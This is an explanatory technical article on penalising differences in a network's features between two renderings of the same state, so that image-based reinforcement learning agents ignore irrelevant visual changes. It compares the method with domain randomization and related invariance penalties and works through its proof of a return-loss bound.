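# Penalising feature differences to make reinforcement learning agents ignore irrelevant visual changes

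## Why do trained agents react to changes that do not matter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program is called the agent, and what it acts on, such as a video game or a robot arm, is called its environment. A well-known weakness of agents that learn from images is that they can master a task and then fail at it when the background is repainted. To address this, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) proposed a feature penalty in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the agent's network processes two renderings of the same situation and is penalised for the difference between its internal responses.

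The standard small example is a pole hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a track. The pole tips over unless something corrects it, and the agent can push the cart left or right. The state consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, the angle of the pole, and how fast that angle is changing. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, balanced a real pole in their laboratory with a controller that received exactly these four numbers. The agent in Slaoui and colleagues' version never receives the state. Its observation is a colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels, stacked with the two frames before it so that motion shows up.

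After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, which here is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. An episode ends when the pole falls or after 200 steps. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action given the observation, for instance 0.9 to "right" and 0.1 to "left" when the pole leans right. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Xu and Tran used γ = 0.99 for balancing, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and a perfect 200-step episode has a return of about 87.

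In all the work that follows, the policy is a deep network, a chain of layers that each multiply their input by adjustable weights, add adjustable offsets and apply a simple nonlinear function. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting every weight and offset slightly in the direction that improves the objective. The first part of the network, the feature extractor f, maps the image to the outputs of a chosen hidden layer, which are called features. The rest, the head, turns the features into action probabilities or, in some algorithms, action values, which are estimates of the return that each action will lead to. Slaoui and colleagues split the network at the last hidden layer, so their head is a single layer.

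### Training against a single background

Suppose the background is white in every training image. Why would the network's output depend on its colour at all?

A toy example shows most of the reason. Suppose background brightness x shifts one feature by wx + b, where w is a weight and b an offset. If the training background is always white, with x = 1, the shift is always w + b. Setting w = 0 and b = 2 gives a shift of 2, as does setting w = 5 and b = −3, so both earn exactly the same return. On a black background, where x = 0, the first still gives 2 but the second gives −3, and the head receives a feature value that may never have occurred in training. Gradient descent does not correct this, because when x is always 1 it changes w and b by equal amounts at every step, leaving the difference between them at its random initial value. In a real network, the same problem arises with thousands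 of background pixels.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more serious case in a linear control problem. They built each observation from two parts. One encodes the state the same way in every level of the task, and the other encodes it differently in each level. With only one training level, a policy can control equally well by reading the state from either part or any mixture of the two. Only a policy that puts no weight on the changing part carries over to new levels. For a one-step form of the problem, they proved that gradient descent cannot remove that weight. In simulations of the longer problem, the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the size of the changing part, and shrank when they added layers or made the network wider.

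The background is constant in the cart-pole case, but it is worse when the background is a useful clue, as it can be in other tasks. The video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* rewards moving right, and the on-screen timer and the clouds change as the character advances. Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached their training target of 5,000 points. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the mean score on 11 unseen levels rose modestly, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of 40.

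Robotics researchers face the same problem today and call it shortcut learning. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds that more data reduces it only when the new data include the relevant variation. For example, training the toy network above for another million episodes on white backgrounds would leave it just as sensitive to black ones.

### Nuisance variation and changes in dynamics

The background colour is a nuisance, which *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines as a random variable that affects the data but carries no information about the task. For an agent, nuisance variation is a change in the observation that alters neither the rewards nor what any action does. A randomization φ is a function that turns an observation s into another rendering of the same state. If φ makes the background green, φ(s) shows the same cart and leaning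 pole against green. The best action is the same for s and φ(s), so a good policy need not treat them differently. Invariance means giving the same features, or the same actions, for every rendering of a state.

A heavier pole, by contrast, changes the dynamics. The same push now produces a different motion, so the agent should adapt, or it might drop the pole. Slaoui and colleagues explicitly distinguish visual changes from changes in dynamics, and their method addresses only visual changes.

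The same transformation can be a nuisance for one task and informative for another, as *Visual Representations* (2014) points out. A cart-pole agent can ignore the background colour, but a driving agent needs the colour of a traffic light. Some changes that seem purely visual also alter what the agent should do. Raising the table under a cup shifts the image, but it also changes the joint angles a robot needs to reach the cup with its gripper. Moving from a simulator to a real robot always changes the dynamics as well as the appearance, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. Making an agent invariant to nuisance changes can therefore solve only part of the problem in robotics.

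### Domain randomization

The obvious fix for training on a single white background is to use many backgrounds. In domain randomization, the training program draws a new version of the environment from a chosen set, called the randomization range, at the start of each episode. The agent is trained to maximize its average return over this range.

Roboticists adopted randomization because collecting experience on real robots is slow and expensive. Simulation is cheaper, but its images never quite match a camera's. They hoped that with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation of the simulation. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the visual form to 2017 work by Josh Tobin and colleagues, who trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects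 to within about 1.5 cm. In the same year, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine flew a real quadrotor using a policy trained in randomized simulation. Others extended the idea to mass, friction and delay, and in 2019 OpenAI used it to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube.

Slaoui and colleagues argue that the technique slows learning because the agent has to earn its reward in every version. They also argue that the trained policy can perform well in some versions and badly in others, a difference hidden by its average score. In their alternative, the agent acts only in one reference version, and the other renderings are used only to compute the feature penalty.

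They cited Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), *Active Domain Randomization*, for both complaints. Mehta and colleagues first varied the strength of a simulated moon lander's main engine from 8 to 20, where the default is 13 and weaker engines make landing harder. Agents trained on uniform draws from the whole range failed at the weak end, while agents trained only on the hard stretch from 8 to 11 did better across the full range. With a simulated arm that pushes a puck, uniform randomization made the agent lose good behaviour it had learned early in training. With a reaching arm and eight randomized parameters, results varied widely between runs, and they remained inconsistent when the team transferred five policies per method to real robots and tested each policy on 25 goals. Their own method, which learns to pick the versions where the agent's current behaviour differs most from its behaviour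 in the reference version, produced steadier policies.

This history explains where the complaints about domain randomization came from, but it is weak evidence about colour, because engine strength, friction and torque are all part of the dynamics. Mehta and colleagues blamed the uniform mixing of hard and easy versions, but a green background does not make a pole harder to balance. If domain randomization also does badly with colours, there must be a different reason, and the evidence has to come from experiments with colours.

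Domain randomization remained in use despite the complaints. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to open real doors using a colour camera. When every surface in training was the same default grey, success on unfamiliar doors was 5–20%, depending on the type of door. Success rose to 66–70% with random solid colours and varied lighting, roughly the 2017 approach, and to 81–86% with the full set of realistic textures and lighting. *VLK* (2026) reports results for a walking humanoid in simulation under changed lighting and camera positions: 41% success without visual randomization, 90% with it, and 87% when only the lighting was varied in training.

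Other factors can matter more than appearance, though. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms whose policies had learned from simulated demonstrations. On a bell-pressing task, the success rate was 2.7% without randomization. Random backgrounds raised it to 11.5%, random table heights to 36.9%, and all five factors together to 49.7%. The frequency of background changes also mattered. On a cup-placing task, the success rate was 23.1% with a new background in every frame and 10.2% with a new one in every episode.

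Randomization also still has drawbacks. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026), another study of learning from demonstrations, found that background randomization had mixed effects with 100 demonstrations per task and helped on all three tasks with 1,000. He and Xu report that choosing the range is still largely trial and error. Some teams now have language models propose it. Xu and Tran had trouble choosing the range for their real cart-pole when they moved from balancing the pole to swinging it up from below. Only one of the controllers they tried in the laboratory worked, and it had been trained with three physical parameters varied by up to 5%. Controllers trained with four or more parameters varied by up to 10% failed, as did those trained without randomization. Because Xu and Tran widened the range and added parameters at the same time, it is hard to say which change made the controllers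 fail. Other teams improve the simulator itself by correcting it with real measurements or rebuilding it from scans of real rooms. *RoboRender* (2026) replaces random textures with generated photorealistic video.

### Two ways of measuring change

The theoretical argument for the feature penalty uses two standard quantities to express how strongly a policy reacts to a change in the image.

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant K if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for every pair of inputs x and y, and the term usually refers to the smallest such K. For a smooth function of one variable, this is the steepest slope. If the slope is at most 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. For images, a distance between images replaces |x − y|, and K depends on which distance is used.

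The Lipschitz constant also depends on which inputs are allowed. The function x² has a slope of at most 2 between 0 and 1, so its local constant there is 2. Between 0 and 10 the constant is 20, and over all numbers there is no finite one. A global constant has to cover the steepest place anywhere, including places that never come up in practice. The steepness of a balancing policy can vary a lot, since the policy may switch from "left" to "right" within a narrow band of angles around upright and hardly change elsewhere. One can also compare only images that show the same state. The constant then measures sensitivity to irrelevant visual changes, and the switch around upright can stay as sharp as the task requires.

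A policy outputs a set of probabilities, so the left side of the inequality needs a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the policy gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.3 on a white background, and 0.5 to each on a green one. Each probability changes by 0.2, so the total variation distance is half of 0.4, or 0.2. If the two images are 0.1 apart in the chosen distance, the policy's output has changed twice as much as the image, and its Lipschitz constant over such pairs is at least 2.

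## How does the feature penalty work?

Gradient descent needs a loss, a single number to reduce. Every reinforcement learning algorithm comes with its own loss, L_RL. Slaoui and colleagues keep it and add one term:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · E ‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²

θ stands for all the weights and offsets in the network. To compute the added term for one pair of images, the program subtracts the features of φ(s) from the features of s, squares each difference and adds up the squares. E averages over the observations the agent meets under its current policy and over the randomizations in the range. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

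Slaoui and colleagues treat the mix of observations as fixed when they compute the gradient. Training can therefore lower the penalty only by changing the feature extractor, not by teaching the agent to steer the cart into situations where the two renderings happen to give similar features.

The penalty fixes the problem in the earlier toy example, where background brightness x shifted a feature by wx + b. The shift differs by w between a white background (x = 1) and a black one (x = 0), so the penalty is w². The loss is now 25λ higher for w = 5 and b = −3 than for w = 0 and b = 2. The penalty's gradient affects only w, so w and b no longer change by the same amount. The weight w shrinks towards 0 while L_RL keeps w + b at 2.

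The randomization range matters even here. If the program draws x evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is w²/3. If it draws x between 0.5 and 1, the average is w²/12. Both averages are smallest at w = 0, but the second pushes w there only a quarter as hard. A narrow range has a worse drawback in a deep network, because the features can match everywhere inside the range and still differ outside it.

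A network can also get a penalty of zero by producing the same features for every image, but it could not then do the balancing task. Only L_RL rules this out, so the method depends on using both terms together.

### Deep Q-learning with the penalty

For the cart-pole, Slaoui and colleagues used deep Q-learning. The network outputs an action value Q(s, a) for each action a. With the penalty, training goes as follows:

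1. At the start of an episode, the program draws one randomization φ from the range, for example a green background.
2. The agent receives the reference rendering s, with its white background, and chooses an action. Most of the time this is the action with the highest value, and occasionally it is a random one, so that the agent keeps exploring.
3. The environment returns a reward r and the next observation s′. The program saves the step in the replay memory, a large store of past experience, together with the green rendering of the same state.
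4. The program draws a random batch of saved steps. For each one it computes the ordinary loss, (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))², from the white images alone. It computes the penalty from the white and green pair.
5. It takes one gradient step on the sum and returns to step 2, or to step 1 if the episode is over.

Drawing φ once per episode keeps the three stacked frames of an observation in the same colour. A batch still contains many colours, since the replay memory holds many episodes.

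This loss does not include the action values for the green image, so training never directly corrects the network's estimate of the value of pushing right when the background is green. Those estimates become accurate only to the extent that the network's features for the green image come to match its features for the white one, which the head already turns into good values.

In one example update, the agent pushed right and received a reward of 1, and the highest action value for the next observation is 60. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. If the network currently gives 59.4 for pushing right, the ordinary loss is 1. If the network has two features, with values (1.0, 0.5) for the white image and (0.6, 0.8) for the green one, the differences are 0.4 and −0.3. Their squares, 0.16 and 0.09, sum to a penalty of 0.25. With λ = 10, the penalty adds 2.5, for a total loss of 3.5.

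The gradient of the added term is 2 × 10 × (0.4, −0.3) = (8, −6) for the white features and (−8, 6) for the green ones. If a step of size 0.01 acted on the features directly, it would move the white features to (0.92, 0.56) and the green ones to (0.68, 0.74), reducing the penalty from 0.25 to 0.09. The step actually changes the weights that produce the features, so the features don't move by exactly these amounts, and L_RL also affects the white features. The penalty still moves the white features, even though the agent earns all its reward with them. The head gets no gradient from the penalty because it comes after the layer that the penalty compares.

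### Policy gradient with a baseline

The other algorithm Slaoui and colleagues wrote out is policy gradient with a baseline, in which the network outputs action probabilities and the agent samples its actions from them. They used it on a three-by-three grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a fire. The agent receives its position and one extra number instead of an image. The number, +5 or −5, has no effect on the game and stands in for the background colour.

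The agent first plays in the reference version, where the extra number is always +5. For each step, the program computes the return from that step onwards and subtracts the baseline, an estimate of the return the agent usually gets from there. The ordinary loss for the step is −log π(a|s) times this difference. Suppose the agent moved up and its return was 8 where the baseline was 6. The difference is +2, so reducing the loss makes "up" more likely in that square. A return of 4 would have made "up" less likely. The program also adjusts the baseline to fit the returns the agent got.

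The penalty works as before. The program takes the positions the agent has just visited, replaces +5 with −5, and adds λ times the squared distance between the two sets of features. This algorithm has no replay memory, so the agent collects new experience for each update.

The grid also illustrates one way that domain randomization can go wrong when the changes are purely visual. Two paths to the goal are equally good, so an agent that trains on both numbers earns the same reward whether it learns one path or two. Slaoui and colleagues found that such agents regularly learned a different path for each number. This does no harm on nine squares, but in a larger task the network has to learn several solutions where one would be enough. Deep Q-learning is less free to do this because the correct action values do not depend on the colour, but the network only approximates those values, and its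 errors can differ between colours. The feature penalty increases the loss for separate solutions, provided that their features differ.

For a car-racing game, the team used a third algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They tried λ = 10 and λ = 50. The penalty needed no changes, since it requires only a loss function to be added to and a hidden layer whose features can be compared.

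### What the method requires

The feature penalty first requires a second image of exactly the same state. A simulator can easily produce one by freezing the scene, changing the background colour and rendering again. A real robot's camera captures only one image at each moment, and the robot and nearby objects will have moved by the time someone changes the background. With a real camera, the only way to get the second image is to edit the first.

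Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022), in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions*, argue that it matters whether a scene is re-rendered or its finished image is altered. A simulator can change the colours in a scene without moving any objects. An operation on the finished image usually doesn't take account of what the image shows, so a distortion or a random patch may remove the distance information that the agent needs for control. They worked with simulated bodies whose colours, background video and camera angle all kept changing, and their program made two images at every time step. Both images could have been altered, but they used one clean image and one altered one, which took less computation and made the training data less variable. The feature penalty uses the same pairing, although their agent learned action values from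 both images.

The extra image also increases the memory and computation needed for training. A stacked cart-pole observation has 84 × 84 × 9 = 63,504 numbers, and the replay memory has to store a second set for each state. Each update also needs another pass through the feature extractor. In return, the agent needs less experience in the environment, so the method is worthwhile when acting in the environment, rather than processing images, is the slow part of training.

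A person chooses the range of randomizations. In the larger of two cart-pole ranges, Slaoui and colleagues let red and blue take any value from 0 to 1 and kept green at 0.5 or above, which covers half of all colours. The algorithm does not check whether every randomization in the range is irrelevant to the task. If someone includes a change that does matter, the penalty discourages features that the agent needs, and only L_RL counteracts this.

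### Perturbing the image with a random network

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) independently developed almost the same penalty in *Network Randomization*. They wanted a method that works without access to a simulator, so they made the second image by passing the first through a random convolution. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window around it, using the same weights everywhere in the image. Here the window is three by three pixels, which requires 81 weights for a colour image, all drawn at random. Two patches of the same colour therefore still match afterwards, and outlines stay roughly in place, while colours and fine textures change completely.

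Lee and colleagues' agent also acts on the perturbed images, which is the main difference from the method of Slaoui and colleagues. In each round of training, the program draws new random weights for a convolution that perturbs everything the agent sees. The agent then plays for 256 steps in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. The training loss is PPO's usual loss on the perturbed images plus β times the squared distance between the features of each clean image and those of its perturbed version, again at the last hidden layer, with β = 0.002. Lee and colleagues call the added term a feature-matching loss.

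Training only on perturbed images can make learning harder, so the program leaves the images unchanged with probability 0.1. Lee and colleagues tried other probabilities, and 0.1 gave the best results on unseen levels. They also tried inserting the random convolution deeper in the network, but the deeper they put it, the worse the agent did on unseen levels. After training, the program makes ten randomly perturbed copies of each observation, runs the policy on all ten and averages the action probabilities. Using more than ten copies gave little further improvement.

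The squared distance grows with the number of features and their typical size, and the ordinary losses of the two algorithms have different scales. We therefore can't conclude from β = 0.002 and λ = 10 that one team applied the penalty thousands of times more strongly.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the matching term adds when the policy already trains on perturbed images. On a single level of CoinRun, a platform game in which the character runs to a coin, the term raised success on unseen backgrounds from 76.7% to 78.1%, a difference well within the spread between their three runs. Ordinary PPO reached 34.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from acting and learning on perturbed images, and the experiment gives little evidence about what the penalty can do alone. The design of Slaoui and colleagues tests this more cleanly, because the penalty is the only part of training that uses other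 colours.

### Penalising the policy's output

*Improving the Generalization of Visual Navigation Policies Using Invariance Regularization* (Aractingi, Dance and colleagues, 2019) applies the penalty at the end of the network. It adds a term that encourages the policy itself to be invariant to "variations in the observations that ought not to affect the action taken". The features of the two renderings can differ, as long as the policy's output is the same for both.

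An earlier summary of the work by Aractingi and colleagues describes it as a combination of reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. This description helps explain an output penalty, because the agent learns from reward what to do in one rendering, and the policy's response there then serves as the correct answer for the other rendering. *Systems and methods for improving generalization in visual navigation* (Perez, Silander and colleagues, 2022), a related patent from the same four researchers, describes training on several virtual indoor environments together with a varied copy of each. This is closer to domain randomization than the single reference version used by Slaoui and colleagues.

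All three schemes have precursors in supervised learning. In the early 1990s Patrice Simard and colleagues introduced tangent propagation for recognising handwritten digits. They penalised the slope of the network's output in the direction of a small rotation or shift of the digit, so that a slightly turned 7 would still be recognised as a 7. In 2016 Stephan Zheng and colleagues proposed stability training, which adds noise to an image and penalises the change in the network's output, while the ordinary loss uses only the clean image. Slaoui and colleagues use nearly the same method for reinforcement learning. They cite earlier work on consistency losses, from Philip Bachman and colleagues in 2014 to Qizhe Xie and colleagues in 2019, which trains a classifier to give similar predictions for an image and an altered copy. That work aimed to reduce the number of labelled images needed, since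 a consistency loss needs no labels. Robotics researchers had also trained networks to give similar features for simulated and real scenes, but they needed to know the target scene in advance, whereas the feature penalty needs only a range of scenes that one hopes will include it.

### Features or outputs?

Aractingi and colleagues tested their output penalty in VizDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter *Doom*. It has hundreds of wall and floor textures, so researchers can train an agent to navigate with some textures and test it with others. Agents without the penalty overfitted even when they trained in several environments at once. Agents with the penalty did better in unseen environments. An output penalty can therefore help in a first-person 3D world, which is much harder than a pole against a plain background, but these results don't show whether a feature penalty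 would have helped more or less.

Slaoui and colleagues tested this on the cart-pole by moving the penalty from the last hidden layer to the output and training ten times with different random seeds. A larger λ made training worse but made the agents' scores more even across background colours. They attribute the worse training to competition between the two parts of the loss. L_RL and an output penalty both act directly on the network's outputs and can pull them in different directions, while a penalty on the features leaves the head free to adjust.

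This explanation is plausible for the early stages of training. If the outputs are action values, L_RL pulls the value for the white image towards its target, while the penalty pulls that value towards the one for the green image, which is still arbitrary. But the explanation is incomplete. Moving the white features also moves the outputs, so a feature penalty interferes with L_RL too, one layer earlier. And by the end of training, the output penalty need not conflict with L_RL, because a network with correct action values for every colour has an output penalty of zero.

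Part of the trouble may be scale. With γ = 0.99, a good cart-pole agent has action values approaching 87. If the values for green are off by a tenth, the difference is about 8.7 and its square is about 76, so λ = 10 would add more than 700 to a loss that may otherwise be around 1. The same λ would have only a mild effect on features of ordinary size. A fair comparison of the two penalties therefore needs a suitable λ for each. Another remedy would be to hold the white image's output fixed when computing the penalty, so that the penalty directly adjusts only the green image's output and not the one that the reward is training. Some interference would remain, because the same weights process both images.

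A feature penalty has the practical advantage of comparing more numbers for each pair of images than an output penalty does. The network that Slaoui and colleagues adapted for the cart-pole, a 2015 design for playing Atari games, has 512 features in its last hidden layer. The cart-pole has only two actions, so a feature penalty compares hundreds of numbers per pair where an output penalty compares two. Many algorithms also use one feature extractor for both the policy and the estimate of the return, so matching the features makes both more stable.

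The argument for penalising output differences instead is that the agent's behaviour depends only on its outputs. Suppose the features are again (1.0, 0.5) on white and (0.6, 0.8) on green, and the head computes a score for "right" while the score for "left" stays at 0. If the head multiplies the two features by 3 and 4 and adds the results, the score is 5 for both images, and the policy chooses "right" with a probability of 0.99 on either colour. The feature penalty is still 0.25, so it keeps pushing the features together even though their difference does not affect the policy. If the head multiplies them by 4 and −3 instead, the scores are 2.5 and 0, and the probability of "right" drops from 0.92 on white to 0.50 on green. The feature penalty is 0.25 for both heads, whereas an output penalty would be zero for the first and large for the second.

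An output penalty is also closer to the Lipschitz constant over randomizations, which compares action probabilities by their total variation distance. Output penalties usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p log(p/q) over the actions, where p and q are the probabilities for the two images. For the earlier example of 0.7 and 0.3 on white against 0.5 and 0.5 on green, the KL divergence is 0.082. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.203 here, and the true distance is 0.2. So a small KL divergence ensures a small change in behaviour whatever the head's weights are. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to limit the difference in reward in terms of the divergence.

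KL divergence can't be applied directly in deep Q-learning, because the network outputs values, not probabilities. The penalty has to compare the values themselves, and even a small difference can change which action the agent chooses. If "left" and "right" are worth 50.0 and 49.9 on white but 49.9 and 50.0 on green, the squared difference is only 0.02, yet the agent switches from left to right. The mistake matters little here because the two actions are almost equally good.

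Later work mostly favours penalising differences in outputs rather than features, at least for algorithms with an explicit policy. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares adding a KL penalty with only training the policy on altered images. It proves that training on altered images already applies an implicit KL penalty, but that this penalty makes the policy invariant only after the critic, the part of the network that estimates returns, has become invariant. The implicit penalty also encourages more random behaviour, which made training less stable in the experiments. The paper therefore recommends adding an explicit KL penalty.

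*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) applies the same idea to much larger vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions, during fine-tuning with PPO. One term reduces the KL divergence between the policy's outputs for an original image and for a version with an irrelevant change. A second term increases the divergence when the change calls for a different movement. Without the second term, a network that responds to nothing would incur no penalty, a weakness of every pure invariance penalty, whether it compares features or outputs. The second term also requires altered images in which the right action is different, which the cart-pole method did not need.

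## How does a policy's Lipschitz constant limit the loss of reward?

Suppose an agent has learned to balance a pole on a white background, and the background then changes to green. Slaoui and colleagues proved a limit on how much return the agent can lose, based on how far the policy's action probabilities shift between two images of the same state. The proof is sound, but the limit is useful only when the shift is very small.

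### The definition and the bound

The Lipschitz constant over randomizations, K, is the largest ratio of the change in the policy to the change in the image:

K = sup D_TV(π(·|φ₁(s)), π(·|φ₂(s))) / |φ₁(s) − φ₂(s)|

π(·|φ₁(s)) is the policy's probability distribution over actions given the image φ₁(s), D_TV is the total variation distance, and |φ₁(s) − φ₂(s)| is the distance between the two images. The supremum, sup, is the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches over all states s and all pairs of randomizations in the range.

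Every comparison uses the same state s on both sides, so a policy can react sharply to the angle of the pole without raising K, and it can be optimal with K = 0.

Let η₁ and η₂ be the expected returns of the same policy under two randomizations φ₁ and φ₂. Let r_max be the largest size of any single reward, positive or negative, and let d be the largest distance between φ₁(s) and φ₂(s) over all states. Proposition 1 of Slaoui and colleagues then gives two bounds, with t counting the steps from 0:

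|η₁ − η₂| ≤ 2 r_max Σ γᵗ min(1, (t + 1)·K·d) ≤ 2 r_max·K·d / (1 − γ)²

A background colour affects neither the rewards nor the dynamics, so it can change the return only by changing the agent's actions. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem for policies that react only to the current observation. Running an image-based policy in a new rendering produces exactly the same probabilities of states and actions as running a different policy in the unchanged environment. The problem is then to determine how far apart the returns of two similar policies can be, which theorists had already studied for years.

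### The proof

Let p_t(s, a) be the probability that the agent on white is in state s at step t and takes action a there. Let q_t(s, a) be the same probability on green. Each expected return is a sum of γᵗ × probability × reward over all steps, states and actions. The rewards are the same for both colours, so only the probabilities differ:

|η₁ − η₂| ≤ r_max Σ γᵗ Σ |p_t(s, a) − q_t(s, a)| = 2 r_max Σ γᵗ D_TV(p_t, q_t)

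The factor of 2 appears because the total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference. We still have to bound D_TV(p_t, q_t) at each step.

The proof relies mainly on a lemma about the joint probability of a state and an action, which is the probability of the state times the probability of the action in that state. According to the lemma, the distance between two such joint distributions is at most the distance between their state distributions plus the largest distance between their action distributions in any one state. To see why, we can change the white joint distribution into the green one in two steps. The first step replaces the white action probabilities with the green ones but keeps the white state probabilities, which moves the joint distribution by at most the largest action distance. The second step replaces the white state probabilities with the green ones, which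 moves it by exactly the distance between the state distributions. The distance between the white and green joint distributions is at most the sum of these two changes.

In every state, the ratio is at most K by definition and the images are at most d apart, so the action probabilities differ by at most K·d.

Let D_t be the distance between the white and green state probabilities at step t. Both episodes start in the same way, so D₀ = 0. The same rule turns each state and action into a next state for both colours. Applying one rule to two distributions can't push them further apart, so D_{t+1} is at most the joint distance at step t. By the lemma, that joint distance is at most D_t + K·d. D_t therefore grows by at most K·d per step and is at most t·K·d after t steps.

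The action at step t adds one more K·d, so D_TV(p_t, q_t) is at most (t + 1)·K·d. With K·d = 0.001 this means 0.001 at the first step, 0.002 at the second and 0.1 at the hundredth. A total variation distance never exceeds 1, hence the "min" in the first bound. Dropping the "min" gives the second, looser bound, because Σ (t + 1)γᵗ = 1/(1 − γ)². (Squaring 1 + γ + γ² + … produces the term γᵗ exactly t + 1 times.)

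Little of this was new in late 2019. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a study of agents that learn partly from a learned simulation of their environment, contains the same lemma and the same growth per step. If the simulation is perfect, its bound on the gap in return is 2 r_max·γε/(1 − γ)² + 2 r_max·ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest change in the policy. This simplifies to 2 r_max·ε/(1 − γ)². Slaoui and colleagues replaced ε with K·d and kept the cap at 1, which gives the tighter of their two bounds.

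### Why small differences compound

With γ = 0.99, roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps count towards the return. The agent can act differently on green at each of these steps, and each different action can lower about the next 100 rewards. The looser bound multiplies these two numbers, so it contains the square of 1/(1 − γ).

The same thing happens in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The expert corresponds to the policy on white, and the copy to the policy on green. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) credits Ross and Bagnell (2010) with the basic result that a copy that errs with probability ε can lose reward in proportion to εH² over an episode of H steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared H to the agent's inability to recover from a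 mistake.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for 200 steps, has a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each step, and earns nothing after its first mistake. On average, it loses about 19 out of a possible 200. If each mistake removed only that step's reward, the average loss would be 0.2.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) constructs an example in which the loss grows with 1/(1 − γ)², up to a constant factor. Proving a bound that grows more slowly therefore requires an assumption about the task.

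A single wrong push usually matters less in pole balancing than in that example, because the next few pushes can correct it. An identity that *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) traces to Kakade and Langford (2002) can account for this. It measures how much better or worse each action the agent chooses on green is than the white policy's usual behaviour in the same state, judged by the return that would follow if the white policy took over afterwards. The average of these differences over the states visited on green, divided by 1 − γ, is exactly the difference in return between green and white.

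The gap is therefore at most K·d·G/(1 − γ), where G is the largest difference in return between two actions in any single state. If K·d = 0.01 and a wrong push never reduces the return by more than 1, the gap is at most 1. The looser bound of Proposition 1 gives 200 for the same K·d because it allows for a wrong action that loses all future reward. A real cart-pole lies between these cases. A wrong push makes almost no difference when the pole is near upright, but can lose the reward from the rest of the episode when the pole is about to fall.

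*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) relates the loss from disturbed observations to both the largest change in the policy and how widely the expected return varies between states. Training can therefore make an agent more robust by steering it away from situations where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, even if its policy still reacts to the disturbance.

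### How small does K·d have to be?

Take r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. Every return then lies between −100 and 100, so no two returns can differ by more than 200, whatever the policy does. The two bounds compare with this limit as follows:

| K·d | Looser bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 87 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 191 |

At K·d = 0.01 the looser bound equals the largest possible gap, 2 r_max/(1 − γ), so it adds no information. The bound, 2 r_max·K·d/(1 − γ)², is smaller than that gap only when K·d is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this means the probability of pushing right must differ between two colours by less than one percentage point in every state. In the earlier example the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.5, a difference more than twenty times too large. The tighter bound stays below 200 at larger values of K·d, but a bound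 of 191 is of little use when the largest possible gap is 200.

The bounds for the cart-pole are somewhat tighter than the table suggests, because its rewards are never negative. If we count the steps after a fall as steps with reward 0, then subtract ½ from every reward, both returns drop by the same amount and r_max halves, which halves both bounds. Episodes also stop after 200 steps, so the sum can stop there too. The gap is then at most about 6 with K·d = 0.001 and at most 50 with K·d = 0.01, compared with a perfect return of 87.

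As γ approaches 1, the looser bound grows without limit. Slaoui and colleagues used γ = 1 on their three-by-three grid, so only the tighter bound was usable. With their limit of ten steps and K·d = 0.01, the sum is 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.10 = 0.55, and the bound is 1.1 times r_max. They could calculate the bound directly because the grid has only nine positions and two values of the irrelevant number. Cart-pole has too many images, across all colours, to check every one, and a sample gives only a lower bound on K.

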